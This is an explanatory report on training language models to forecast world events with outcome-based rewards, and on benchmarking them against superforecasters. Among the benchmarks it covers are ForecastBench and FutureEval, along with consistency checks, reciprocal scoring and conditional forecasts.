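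Developers also have to choose a reward for giving no forecast. Afifi and colleagues set it at 0.55, equivalent to a Brier penalty of 0.45, so even an uninformed forecast of 50% scores better than no forecast. Their model gave a forecast on 79% of test questions before training and on nearly all of them afterwards.

A model trained with a proper score can still produce unreadable text. When Turtel and colleagues removed the division in 2025, the extreme forecasts mostly disappeared, but some answers switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence or broke off into fragments. The researchers added penalties for foreign-language passages, gibberish and missing explanations, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

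### Gains from fixed evidence

In the simplest setup, a program collects the evidence for each question before training starts, and the model learns only to turn that evidence into a probability. The table shows results from two studies of this kind, where lower scores are better.

| Study and test questions | Brier score before | Brier score after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
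|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025: 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.089 | 0.062 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026: 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.218 | 0.104 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026: 500 written by a model | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.173 | 0.060 |

The 2025 study trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from Polymarket and about 100,000 that a language model had written. The score of 0.190 comes from combining seven forecasts per question, so it is only partly due to training. The model with that score was trained with ReMax, which subtracts a learned estimate of the reward instead of the group's average. GRPO without the division did about as well, at 0.192, with a slightly lower calibration error of 0.054.

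OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, scored 0.202 on the same questions. Polymarket's prices were clearly more accurate than either model, at 0.151. Even so, simulated bets that followed the trained model made a profit of $52 on $433 staked. A forecaster that is less accurate overall can still use information that the price doesn't reflect. Almost all the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%.

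The 2026 study *Future-as-Label* reported larger gains with only 5,120 training questions, but its model, Qwen3-32B, was much worse at forecasting to begin with. The model's original score of 0.247 on the Metaculus questions was barely better than always saying 50%. Squaring the calibration errors suggests that very roughly half of the improvement came from making the model's confidence more realistic. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model improved its score only to 0.239, so training helped much more than averaging. The trained model also beat an untrained model seven times its size, which scored 0.211.

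Mantic's project shows that training can also help a model that already forecasts fairly well. Training gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions raised its baseline score from 38.6 to 45.8 (higher is better), marginally above Gemini 3 Pro. When the model worked without Mantic's research and its tools for estimating when an event will happen, training added only 3 points instead of 7.

The comparison with Gemini calls for caution because some of Mantic's training outcomes came after the events in the test and could have given the trained model hints about them. The training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, while the test questions came from a tournament in the second quarter of 2025. Turtel and colleagues avoided this problem in 2025 by testing only on forecasts dated after the last training question had been settled.

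Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster-8B on 302 questions from May to August 2025, after its training data ended. It had a better open-answer score than gpt-oss-120b, a model about 15 times its size, although some larger models named the right answer more often. After training, its long-range forecasts also contradicted one another less. By the paper's measure, a trader exploiting contradictions between its forecasts on related questions would have gained 44% less than before training.

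### Training the search as well

Evidence collected in advance limits what a model can achieve, because training cannot recover a fact that the search missed. Some developers therefore let the model search during training and reward the whole process, but they then have to stop it from finding the answer. Afifi and colleagues blocked betting sites, discarded pages dated after the forecast, and had a second model check each remaining result for hints about the outcome.

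The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model on 2,113 Polymarket questions and tested it on 265 later ones. It scored 0.254, where lower is better, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256. The gap is far too small to establish which is better. Every model in the comparison scored worse than 0.25, which a program would get by always answering 50% or by declining every question, because the scorers counted a missing forecast as 0.25. The questions were hard, since the researchers kept only those that the market put between 10% and 90%, but the market scored 0.189.

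The improvement in calibration is more convincing. Training reduced the calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128, lower than that of any frontier model in the test. Much of what the model learned was apparently how to choose a probability, since the error also fell, from 0.170 to 0.103, in a version trained and tested without search. Afifi and colleagues instead describe the improvement as learning to forecast by learning to search.

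Ye and colleagues measured separately how much training improved a model's search for evidence and its use of that evidence. Their system, AlphaBet, trains GLM-4.5-Air to search for news and forecast the same event on several dates before it is settled. To test search, they gave the same set of language models the articles found by the trained model and those found by the untrained one, then compared the resulting forecasts. The trained model's articles improved the Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read identical articles, the trained model's Brier score was better by 0.058 to 0.060. About four-fifths of the gain therefore came from better use of the evidence.

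Overall, AlphaBet improved the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, close to Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.624. These scores look worse than the others in this section because they use Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2, on questions that often had several possible answers. Giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.771.

Using several dates per event produced much of the improvement. A model trained on the same 1,028 events with one date each scored only 0.668. The extra dates helped most with early forecasts, improving the score by 0.072 when the event was more than two weeks away and by 0.017 in the last three days. Letting the model carry notes from one date to the next didn't help. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because the reward for each forecast didn't include credit for notes that improved a later one.

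*FutureWorld* (2026) trains a model on questions that are still open. The model searches the live web, makes its forecasts and receives its reward once the outcomes are known. The answers don't need to be hidden, since nobody knows them yet, but training has to wait for the events to happen.

### When training damaged the forecasts

In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a model to estimate, at each play of an American football game, the chance that the team with the ball would win. They found that rewarding the model according to its Brier score against the result of that one game damaged its calibration and made its written reasoning incoherent.

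The researchers fixed this with two changes. First, they scored the model's forecast against an empirical win rate instead of the result of the game. For example, if teams in a similar position had won 62 of 100 past games, the model got the best reward for saying 62%, whoever won this time. Second, they stopped the training from changing the reasoning, either by having the model give its number directly or by applying a gradient mask, which limits the updates to the words that state the forecast. With the win-rate reward and no written reasoning, a 7-billion-parameter model became as well calibrated as the betting market.

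An accurate win rate gives the same training signal on average as individual results, because both favour forecasts that match the true chance. The win rate removes the luck in individual results, so noise is a plausible cause of the damage. However, the other studies also rewarded single outcomes, and their forecasts improved.

Dividing by the spread could explain part of the difference. Most of the successful teams removed the division, and keeping it would be enough to ruin calibration. The win-rate reward's success doesn't rule this out, because that reward would work even with the division. When the target is fixed at 62%, forecasts closer to 62% always get higher rewards, so dividing changes the size of the update but not its direction.

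The football data may also contain less information than its size suggests, because all the plays in a game share one result. A hundred plays from the same game provide far fewer than a hundred independent outcomes. AlphaBet also reused each outcome, but only about four times on average.

Written reasoning may not have helped much in football. A table of past results matched the trained model's Brier score, so a short list of facts about the state of the game seems to contain most of what the model could use. But to forecast the next prime minister, a model has to compare candidates and weigh conflicting reports. Better reasoning should lead to better forecasts there, so training can reinforce useful reasoning along with the noise.

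The results also conflict less than they seem to, because most of the successful studies measured the forecasts without checking whether the reasoning supported them. Some of the models that improved may reason as poorly as the football model. Turtel and colleagues' 2025 model produced gibberish until they penalised it for doing so. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), warns that rewarding single outcomes can encourage reasoning that rationalises the result.

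Singh and colleagues' win-rate reward isn't available for most world events. Almost any situation in a football game has close precedents among thousands of past games, but Ukraine has had few changes of prime minister, each in different circumstances. Grouping loosely similar events would reduce the effect of luck in a single outcome but introduce errors from poor comparisons. The gradient mask doesn't need similar past events, so developers could test it on ordinary forecasting questions.

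### Calibration on other tasks

Chandak and colleagues found that training OpenForecaster-8B on forecasting questions also made it better calibrated on three standard tests of factual knowledge, scientific questions and general reasoning. They suggest using the better calibration to reduce false statements, for example by replacing any answer below 10% confidence with "I do not know".

Damani and colleagues tested transfer between other kinds of questions by giving the model trained on questions about paragraphs six unfamiliar question sets, including mathematics, trivia and science.

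| Training | Calibration error on the training task | Average calibration error on six other sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong answers only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 |

RLCR halved the calibration error on unfamiliar questions, while ordinary training increased it. But the remaining error of 0.21 is still large, since it means the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. The model also sometimes assigned high confidence to two answers that couldn't both be right.

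Even within forecasting, training on one kind of question can fail to improve predictions on another. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model only on open-ended questions, it didn't improve on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so they added 2,000 of those to the final training set. Ye and colleagues applied OpenForecaster's training method to GLM-4.5-Air, then had the model search for its own evidence. Its Brier score improved on one benchmark, from 0.612 to 0.583, but worsened on the other, from 0.731 to 0.765. It also made fewer tool calls, including searches, than before this training, 8.3 per forecast instead of 12.4. Training on evidence already collected may have made it less likely to search for more.

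### Whether ordinary answers become less vague

The models in these studies had to give a number, and most of the training questions already specified the event and the deadline. A user who asks a chatbot what will happen to interest rates specifies neither. A trained model could be excellent at estimating the probability of a rate cut by 31 March and still tell that user that policy will depend on incoming data. The studies graded probabilities and short answers, so they don't show whether training makes ordinary prose more specific.

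This training may also affect how a model answers casual questions, because GRPO reinforces the reasoning as well as the number. Reasoning that leads to good forecasts probably involves base rates, dates and specific evidence, and a model that has practised such reasoning on thousands of questions might use it without being asked. But the training prompts look nothing like a casual question, and models can learn to behave differently in different formats. If a developer later applies RLHF, it could also restore the vague style that raters prefer or reward models score highly.

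Rewarding the prose directly is harder. Chandak and colleagues left out long written forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. One option is Band and colleagues' method, which scores a paragraph by the forecasts a reader makes from it. Applied to world events, this would mean asking the reader to forecast whether the bank will cut rates by 31 March, then rewarding the paragraph according to how well the forecast matched what the bank did.

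A developer could measure the effect of existing training with fewer resources by asking a model the same hundred open questions about the future before and after outcome-based training, without requesting dates or numbers. People who didn't know which version had written each answer would count the claims that specified an event, a deadline and a probability. They would also need to score those claims after the deadlines passed, since a model could become more specific without becoming more accurate.

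## Measuring how good the forecasts are

Each study of outcome-based training used its own questions, so comparing Brier scores across studies makes little sense. To find out which systems forecast best, and whether any match skilled people, researchers run benchmarks that draw every forecaster's questions from the same sources and score the forecasts by the same rules.

### Questions that nobody can answer yet

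The safest benchmarks are live, meaning that they ask about events that haven't happened. Karger, Bastani and colleagues created the best-known one, ForecastBench, at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Tetlock also works. A round goes as follows:

1. The organisers assemble 500 questions. Half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from public data such as share prices and records of armed conflict.
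2. For each market question, they record the current price, which amounts to a probability, and show it to the entrants.
3. Ten days later the entrants submit their probabilities, which they can't revise afterwards.
4. As events happen, a program settles the questions and updates a public leaderboard every night.

A system has to answer at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and each missing forecast counts as 50%, so entrants gain nothing by skipping hard questions. New systems also wait 50 days before joining the main ranking, because early scores are unstable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that no model can have learned the answers in training, because they don't exist yet.

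FutureEval, Metaculus's series of bot tournaments, is also live, and it collects new human forecasts for comparison. In spring 2026, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, each open to them for only 90 minutes. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus had chosen for their records, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it together. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

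Metaculus compares the professionals with a team of the ten best bots. It picks those bots by their scores on questions the professionals didn't answer. If it used questions that both groups answered, it would tend to pick bots that had been lucky on them, and the team would look better than it was.

### Why tests on past events can mislead

Live tests are slow, and nobody can repeat one under the same conditions because newer information keeps appearing on the web. In a backtest, a model instead forecasts events that have already happened, but after its knowledge cutoff. A developer can get thousands of scores in an afternoon and rerun the test on each new version of the model. Most of the training studies used backtests for this reason.

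A backtest is fair only if no information about the outcome reaches the model. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that such leakage takes many forms and makes the results hard to trust. For example, a model may have learned about events after its official cutoff from its training data, since developers don't always publish an exact cutoff and often continue training on newer material after the main run.

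Search is harder to control. A search engine can restrict results to pages published before a certain date, but publishers edit old pages, and an article from March may have a list of the latest headlines beside it. The order of the results can also reveal what happened later. If an obscure politician later became prime minister, a search for candidates may rank old articles about that person first because so many people have since read them.

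The choice of questions can leak information too. Suppose a developer runs a backtest in December 2026 using only questions that have already settled, and one is whether a company will go bankrupt before 2030. That question can have settled by then only if the company went bankrupt, so anyone who knows how the test works can answer "yes" without knowing anything about the company.

A small amount of leakage can distort a comparison. If a model's Brier score would be 0.15 without leakage, and leaked answers reduce its penalty to 0 on 5% of the questions, its score improves by 0.0075. That is three-quarters of the expected improvement from forecasting 70% instead of 60% when the true chance is 70%.

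### How many questions a comparison needs

Even a perfectly clean test can rank two forecasters wrongly if it has too few questions. Suppose that events have a true chance of 70%, and that one forecaster says 70% while a rival says 60%. When an event happens, their Brier penalties are 0.09 and 0.16, so the better forecaster gains 0.07 on the rival. When it doesn't happen, the penalties are 0.49 and 0.36, and the better forecaster loses 0.13. The average lead per question is

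0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01

The lead on any one question varies far more than that. Its two possible values are 0.20 apart, so its standard deviation is

0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.092

Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average lead is 0.092/√n. By the usual convention, a lead is clear when it is at least twice its standard error, so a lead of 0.01 is clear only with about 336 questions or more.

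For any true chance p and rival forecast q, the same steps give

n = 16p(1 − p) / (p − q)²

so halving the gap between two forecasters quadruples the number of questions needed.

| Rival's forecast when the true chance is 70% | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 84 |
| 60% | 336 |
| 65% | 1,344 |

These figures are optimistic. With 336 questions, the lead is twice its standard error on average, but it will fall below that about half the time. An 80% chance of a clear result would take about 660 questions. Related questions add less information than independent ones, so a set with five questions about the same election has to be even larger. With 99 questions, the number that both bots and professionals answered in spring 2026, the forecaster who says 60% would finish ahead about one time in seven.

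### Allowing for easy and hard questions

Entrants who join a live benchmark in different months face different questions, so the organisers need to adjust scores for difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's code and data, explains how the benchmark's main leaderboard does this for market questions. It subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due from the entrant's Brier score.

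Suppose one system scores 0.08 on questions where the market scored 0.07, and another scores 0.16 on questions where the market scored 0.18. Subtracting the market's score gives adjusted scores of +0.01 and −0.02. Lower is better, so the second system ranks higher despite its worse raw score, because it did better than the market. In FRI's simulations, rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true ability, compared with 0.64 for rankings by ordinary Brier score.

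A separate leaderboard for simpler models estimates each question's difficulty from the models' results. It fits one number for each question and one for each model, so that together they match the scores as closely as possible. A question on which every model did badly gets a high number, so a model isn't penalized for answering many such questions.

ForecastBench then converts the adjusted score into Brier Index. As Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains, 50 on this scale is equivalent to always guessing 50%, and 100 is perfect foresight. The superforecasters' score on market questions shows how the conversion works:

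1. Their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830 on 57 settled questions, and the market had 0.1003, so the adjusted score is −0.0173.
2. The program adds the market's average Brier score across all the benchmark's market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. The result is 0.0596.
3. It takes the square root, 0.244, subtracts it from 1 and multiplies by 100, which gives 75.6.

The average in step 2 changes as new questions settle, so the index can change even when the forecasts don't. The superforecasters' index on market questions was 80.3 in April 2026 and 75.6 in August, although they had made all their forecasts in 2024. The market's forecasts were worse on the newer questions, which raised the average by 37%. Comparing one system's index in April with another's in August is therefore a mistake.

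The adjustment also assumes that beating the market is equally hard on every question, but Dominus found that the average entrant did best against the market when the price was near 50%. This could have distorted the comparison between people and AI systems, since they answered different questions, but Dominus estimates that it changes the superforecasters' adjusted score by only 0.0006.

### How AI systems compare with the best people

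In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still had a modest lead over the best model on ForecastBench, GPT-4.5. By July 2026 the lead was too small to distinguish from luck, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, writes subquestions, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, there would be a 41% chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the chance was between 14% and 16%.

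Cassi's was also the first publicly named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. FRI considers market questions the better test of judgment, because dataset questions mostly reward looking up figures and working out base rates, which suits language models. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May.

The superforecasters' score on market questions is based on only 57 questions, so "parity" here means that the data can't distinguish their accuracy from the AI systems', and either could still be better. FRI says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

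FutureEval's results support the same conclusion. It reports the gap between the teams as a head-to-head score. For a yes-or-no question, this score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. The table combines figures from Metaculus and Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December.

| Season | Professionals' lead per question | 95% interval |
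|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | −1 to 18.8 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 | 11.4 to 28.6 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | −2.4 to 4.9 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | about −6 to 7 |

A 20-point lead means that when the professionals gave a 70% probability to the outcome that occurred, the bots typically gave it about 57%. If the lead were 0.26 points, the bots would have given it 69.8%.

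The summer result is imprecise. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would differ by at least 0.26 points 93.5% of the time. The interval in the table, which is derived from that p-value, includes both a professional lead of several points and a bot lead of nearly the same size, so the small change since spring isn't evidence of further progress.

The gap fell from 20 points to about 1, which is much too large a change to be due to chance. A shift towards easier question types explains little of it. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots were 14.8 points behind on yes-or-no questions, 23.2 behind on numerical ones and 32.9 behind on multiple choice. With the spring 2026 mix, which had fewer multiple-choice questions, the same bots would still have been about 18.7 points behind overall.

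The best individual people still have a small advantage over the bots. In the second quarter of 2025, all ten professionals beat every bot. In summer 2026, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. The result depends on selecting good bots, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to anyone. Astral Codex Ten reports that humans came first and second in the spring 2026 Cup, which had about fifty questions, and that a system from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held first place and four other top-ten places in the summer Cup on 20 August. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. Metaculus lists the autumn Cup as running until 1 January 2027,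 so it has no final result yet.

A bot's rank in the Cup can overstate how well it forecasts, because the ranking adds up points and most people answer only a few questions. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a simple bot that Metaculus ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished 33rd of 1,130 in spring, in the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which is below the middle.

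*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concluded in November that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. There is good evidence that they equal top humans, because two benchmarks with different questions and different human forecasters agree on this. The evidence that they beat top humans is still thin, since it comes from ForecastBench's market questions, where the human sample is small, and from a Cup with few questions.

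### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast* (July 2026), it objected that FRI was comparing improving AI systems with human forecasts that were two years old. The 39 superforecasters in the comparison gave their forecasts once, in July 2024. They worked largely alone and updated little, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals.

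FRI acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable with time. The difficulty adjustment applies the superforecasters' old lead over the market to the present, as if the market were still as easy to beat. If traders have since started using AI, prices may have become harder to beat, which would make the comparison unfair to the AI systems. The comparison would favour the AI systems if prices have become less accurate.

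The human score also has an advantage because it is the median of a group's forecasts. A reader commenting on an earlier post by the Forecasting Research Institute argued that comparing one model with a crowd was unfair, since a crowd's median usually beats most of its members. This objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

FutureEval answers the objection better. Its professionals forecast the same questions as the bots in the same season and can talk to one another, and the gap has nearly disappeared there as well. Good Judgment wrote in its article that Metaculus's professionals lead "by a large margin", which was true in 2025 but not of either 2026 result.

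FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. Good Judgment expects little from the round unless the format changes, and would prefer a contest in which people and AI systems keep updating their forecasts on topics that decision-makers choose.

### Forecasting or copying the market

ForecastBench shows entrants a market price, so a system can do fairly well by repeating it. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. FRI runs its own baseline models with and without the price. By Dominus's figures, their median index on market questions is 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely better than always forecasting 50%. Submitting the price unchanged would score 70.9, so the models that saw the price typically did worse by adjusting it.

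Dominus tested whether any of 527 entries beat the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. About 90 entries weren't clearly worse. If none of those had a real advantage, about two should have appeared to beat the price by chance, and two did: Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median.

Dominus argues that these two should be judged without the correction, because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. Tested alone, they have p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. The argument works for the superforecasters, whom FRI chose as its human standard before any results existed. It is weaker for Cassi's system, which drew attention because it had already scored well on many of the same questions.

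The test was also stricter than Dominus's summary suggests. The summary describes entries as failing to beat the price they were shown, but the calculation uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer and more accurate. On questions where both prices are known, the newer one has a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084. A forecaster could therefore beat the displayed price and still lose to the newer one. Of 273 leaderboard entries, 69 scored higher than copying the displayed price would have, although some were probably lucky. Cassi's system beat that level by 5.7 index points and the superforecasters beat it by 4.7.

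The superforecasters saw market prices too, and some of them mention the price in their explanations. A forecast close to the price doesn't prove that the forecaster copied it, since two good forecasters with the same information should often agree.

Good Judgment also describes a backtest by the *Financial Times* on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system did about as well as the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters did better in September 2025, when they put the chance of a cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. But if the market was at 92%, their Brier score was better by only 0.0064. The Fed had met fewer than twenty times in the period, far too few to establish such a small advantage.

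Copying market prices matters most to someone with a question that no market covers, because the system then has no price to copy. AI systems match superforecasters on the dataset questions, which also have no market price, and that is somewhat reassuring. But this result doesn't show how well a system would judge an unusual political crisis.

### Short questions with clear answers

Both benchmarks favour questions that settle soon. In FutureEval's spring season, every question settled between January and May 2026. Typical questions asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, or whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. Short time frames are hard to avoid, because testing ten-year forecasts takes ten years, and the models tested would be obsolete by then.

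Good Judgment also objects to the subjects of the questions. FRI's examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record. Anyone can settle these from a database, and they resemble dataset questions more than the novel situations that Good Judgment's clients ask about. About half of ForecastBench's market questions also have a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room to show skill. If the true chance is 2%, a forecaster who says 5% has an expected Brier penalty only 0.0009 higher than one who says 2%.

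De Neufville, who argued in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, now thinks judgment matters less than he had believed. Human forecasters often use judgment in place of research they don't have time to do. Preseen's system read Amharic election results in Ethiopian government PDFs for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. The ability to read so many sources should also help with other questions that have plenty of documents to read. It may help much less with conditional questions and questions about AI progress or events decades away.

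### What a single score hides

A leaderboard ranks systems by one number, which combines calibration with discrimination. Suppose two systems forecast events of which half happen.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | 74% and 26% | 98% and 2% |
| How often those events happen | 74% and 26% | 80% and 20% |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.0324 |
| Discrimination | 0.0576 | 0.09 |
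| Brier score | 0.1924 | 0.1924 |
| Brier score after recalibration | 0.1924 | 0.16 |
| Log score | −0.57 | −0.80 |

A and B would tie on the Brier score, but A would do much better on the log score. Someone who will use the forecasts unadjusted should choose A, because B's near-certain forecasts are wrong one time in five. A developer with a record of B's past forecasts should choose B, because recalibrating its probabilities would make it clearly the better forecaster.

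Subtracting the market's score doesn't help with this, because it changes both systems' scores by the same amount. Even a separate calibration figure can hide errors that cancel out. If a system's 70% forecasts come true 55% of the time for elections and 85% of the time for company results, and it makes equally many of each, they come true 70% of the time overall. A benchmark could reveal these errors by publishing how often events happened at each stated probability for each kind of question. It would need many more questions to make each group large enough to measure.

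### Tests that demand a number

Neither benchmark measures whether a model gives a scorable forecast without being asked for one, and the training studies don't either. The prompt for Metaculus's own bots contains the question, the conditions for settling it, the day's date and an instruction to finish with "Probability: ZZ%". ForecastBench also requires a probability for every question.

The leading entries also differ from the chatbots most people use, because they are mostly specialised systems that search repeatedly and combine several forecasts. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these systems in accuracy, but that estimate is also about how well the models answer when asked for a probability.

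## Forecasts that are hard to score or that change the outcome

Benchmarks and outcome-based training both rely on questions that settle soon and whose answers don't depend on the forecast. But governments and companies often need answers to questions that won't settle for decades, that depend on a decision that may never be made, or that concern events with no precedent. Sometimes publishing the forecast also changes what happens.

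### Contradictions between forecasts

Nobody can score a forecast about 2040 until 2040, which is too late to train a model that people use now. But researchers can already check whether a model's forecasts contradict one another. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) do this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* by asking models logically related questions.

One of their examples is a model that gives the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance each of winning the same US presidential election. If the model treats its probabilities as prices, it will pay 60 cents for a coupon worth $1 if the Democrats win, and 60 cents for one worth $1 if the Republicans win. A trader who sells it both coupons collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so the model loses at least 20 cents whoever wins.

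Other contradictions are harder to see. Suppose a model gives a 65% chance that inflation will fall, a 60% chance that the central bank will cut its rate if inflation falls, and a 50% chance that both will happen. The first two forecasts imply a 39% chance of both, since 0.65 × 0.60 = 0.39. A trader can exploit the gap with three bets against the model. The table shows the trader's gain in dollars from each bet.

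| Bet | Inflation falls, rate cut | Inflation falls, no cut | Inflation doesn't fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell a $1 coupon on both events for 50 cents | −0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Buy a $1 coupon on a cut for 60 cents, with a refund if inflation doesn't fall | +0.40 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Buy a 60-cent coupon on lower inflation for 39 cents | +0.21 | +0.21 | −0.39 |
| Total | +0.11 | +0.11 | +0.11 |

Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by the guaranteed profit. Their version of the bets follows the log score, so contradictions near 0% or 100% count for more. A model fails a check if the contradiction is at least as bad as giving the two parties probabilities that add up to 110%. By this standard, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed the simplest check more than half the time. That check is whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

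The researchers ran ten checks on eight models, using questions from mid-2024 with known answers. More consistent models tended to have better Brier scores, with a correlation between 0.49 and 0.85 for all the checks together, depending on the questions and the measure. The check in the table above had a stronger correlation, 0.69 to 0.92, while some others had almost none. Part of the correlation arises because stronger models are better at most things. Error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with Brier scores, at 0.38 and 0.55.

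A model can pass many of these checks without making informed forecasts. Answering 50% to every question satisfies seven of the ten, including the simplest, but fails the check in the table because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. A better-informed model could pass all ten and still be wrong, since a forecaster who is mistakenly sure that inflation will rise can answer every related question consistently.

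Forcing a model to be consistent doesn't seem to make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer related questions, then adjusted its forecasts to remove the contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. OpenForecaster became more consistent after training on outcomes, with no reward for consistency. Consistency checks are therefore more useful for identifying bad forecasters than for training. Paleka and colleagues have published a set of checks for events up to 2028 that can already be used for this purpose.

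### Scoring forecasters against one another

Another way to score a distant forecast is to compare it with other people's. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose recruiting forecasters with strong records, dividing them into separate groups, and scoring each one by how close they come to the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to research the question carefully, forecasters can best predict that median by giving their own best estimate of the truth.

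They tested this in June 2021 on 1,284 people, who predicted ten quantities for the end of the month, such as oil prices and Covid cases. One group competed for prizes for accuracy. A second competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third could win prizes only by lottery. The table shows each group's median error, on a scale where lower is better and 0 is the third group's mean.

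| Group | Error of the central forecast | Error over the whole range forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Not scored | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring against real outcomes on the first measure and slightly worse on the second. But people could look up recent figures for all ten quantities, and superforecasters are known to be good at such questions. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether their median would be close to the truth for a question about the next century.

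Forecasters can also agree without being right. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, who win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could all say 0 without any research, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The problem disappears in their model if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always does the serious modelling, because the others must then match that person's answer to win.

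That doesn't help with errors that everyone shares. If all the forecasters believe an event has a 30% chance and the true chance is 70%, they all get perfect scores. To score well, a forecaster who finds an obscure article that changes the answer should ignore it, unless the other group is likely to find it too. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%.

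Language models would probably make shared errors worse, since even models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Training models to match one another's forecasts could reinforce the mistakes they share.

### Questions that begin with "if"

A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If each condition in a test has a 10% chance of coming true, the earlier comparison between forecasts of 70% and 60%, which took about 336 settled questions, would need about 3,360 conditional forecasts.

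Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested models in about late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement, and thought models were still worse than top superforecasters at such questions. FRI is working on a new test. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already sell conditional forecasts.

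Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer a decision-maker's question. Karger and colleagues use the example of mask mandates. A government is more likely to impose one when an epidemic is severe, so a mandate is also evidence that many people are dying. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Severe and mild waves are equally likely, and the government imposes a mandate in 80% of severe waves and 20% of mild ones.

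| | Deaths in a severe wave | Deaths in a mild wave | Conditional forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | 80,000 | 16,000 | 67,200 |
| No mandate | 100,000 | 20,000 | 36,000 |

The mask mandate reduces deaths by a fifth in either kind of wave. But if there is a mandate, the wave has an 80% chance of being severe, so the honest forecast is 0.8 × 80,000 + 0.2 × 16,000, or 67,200 deaths. Without a mandate, it is 36,000. A minister who took the difference between the forecasts to be the mandate's effect would conclude that it nearly doubles the death toll.

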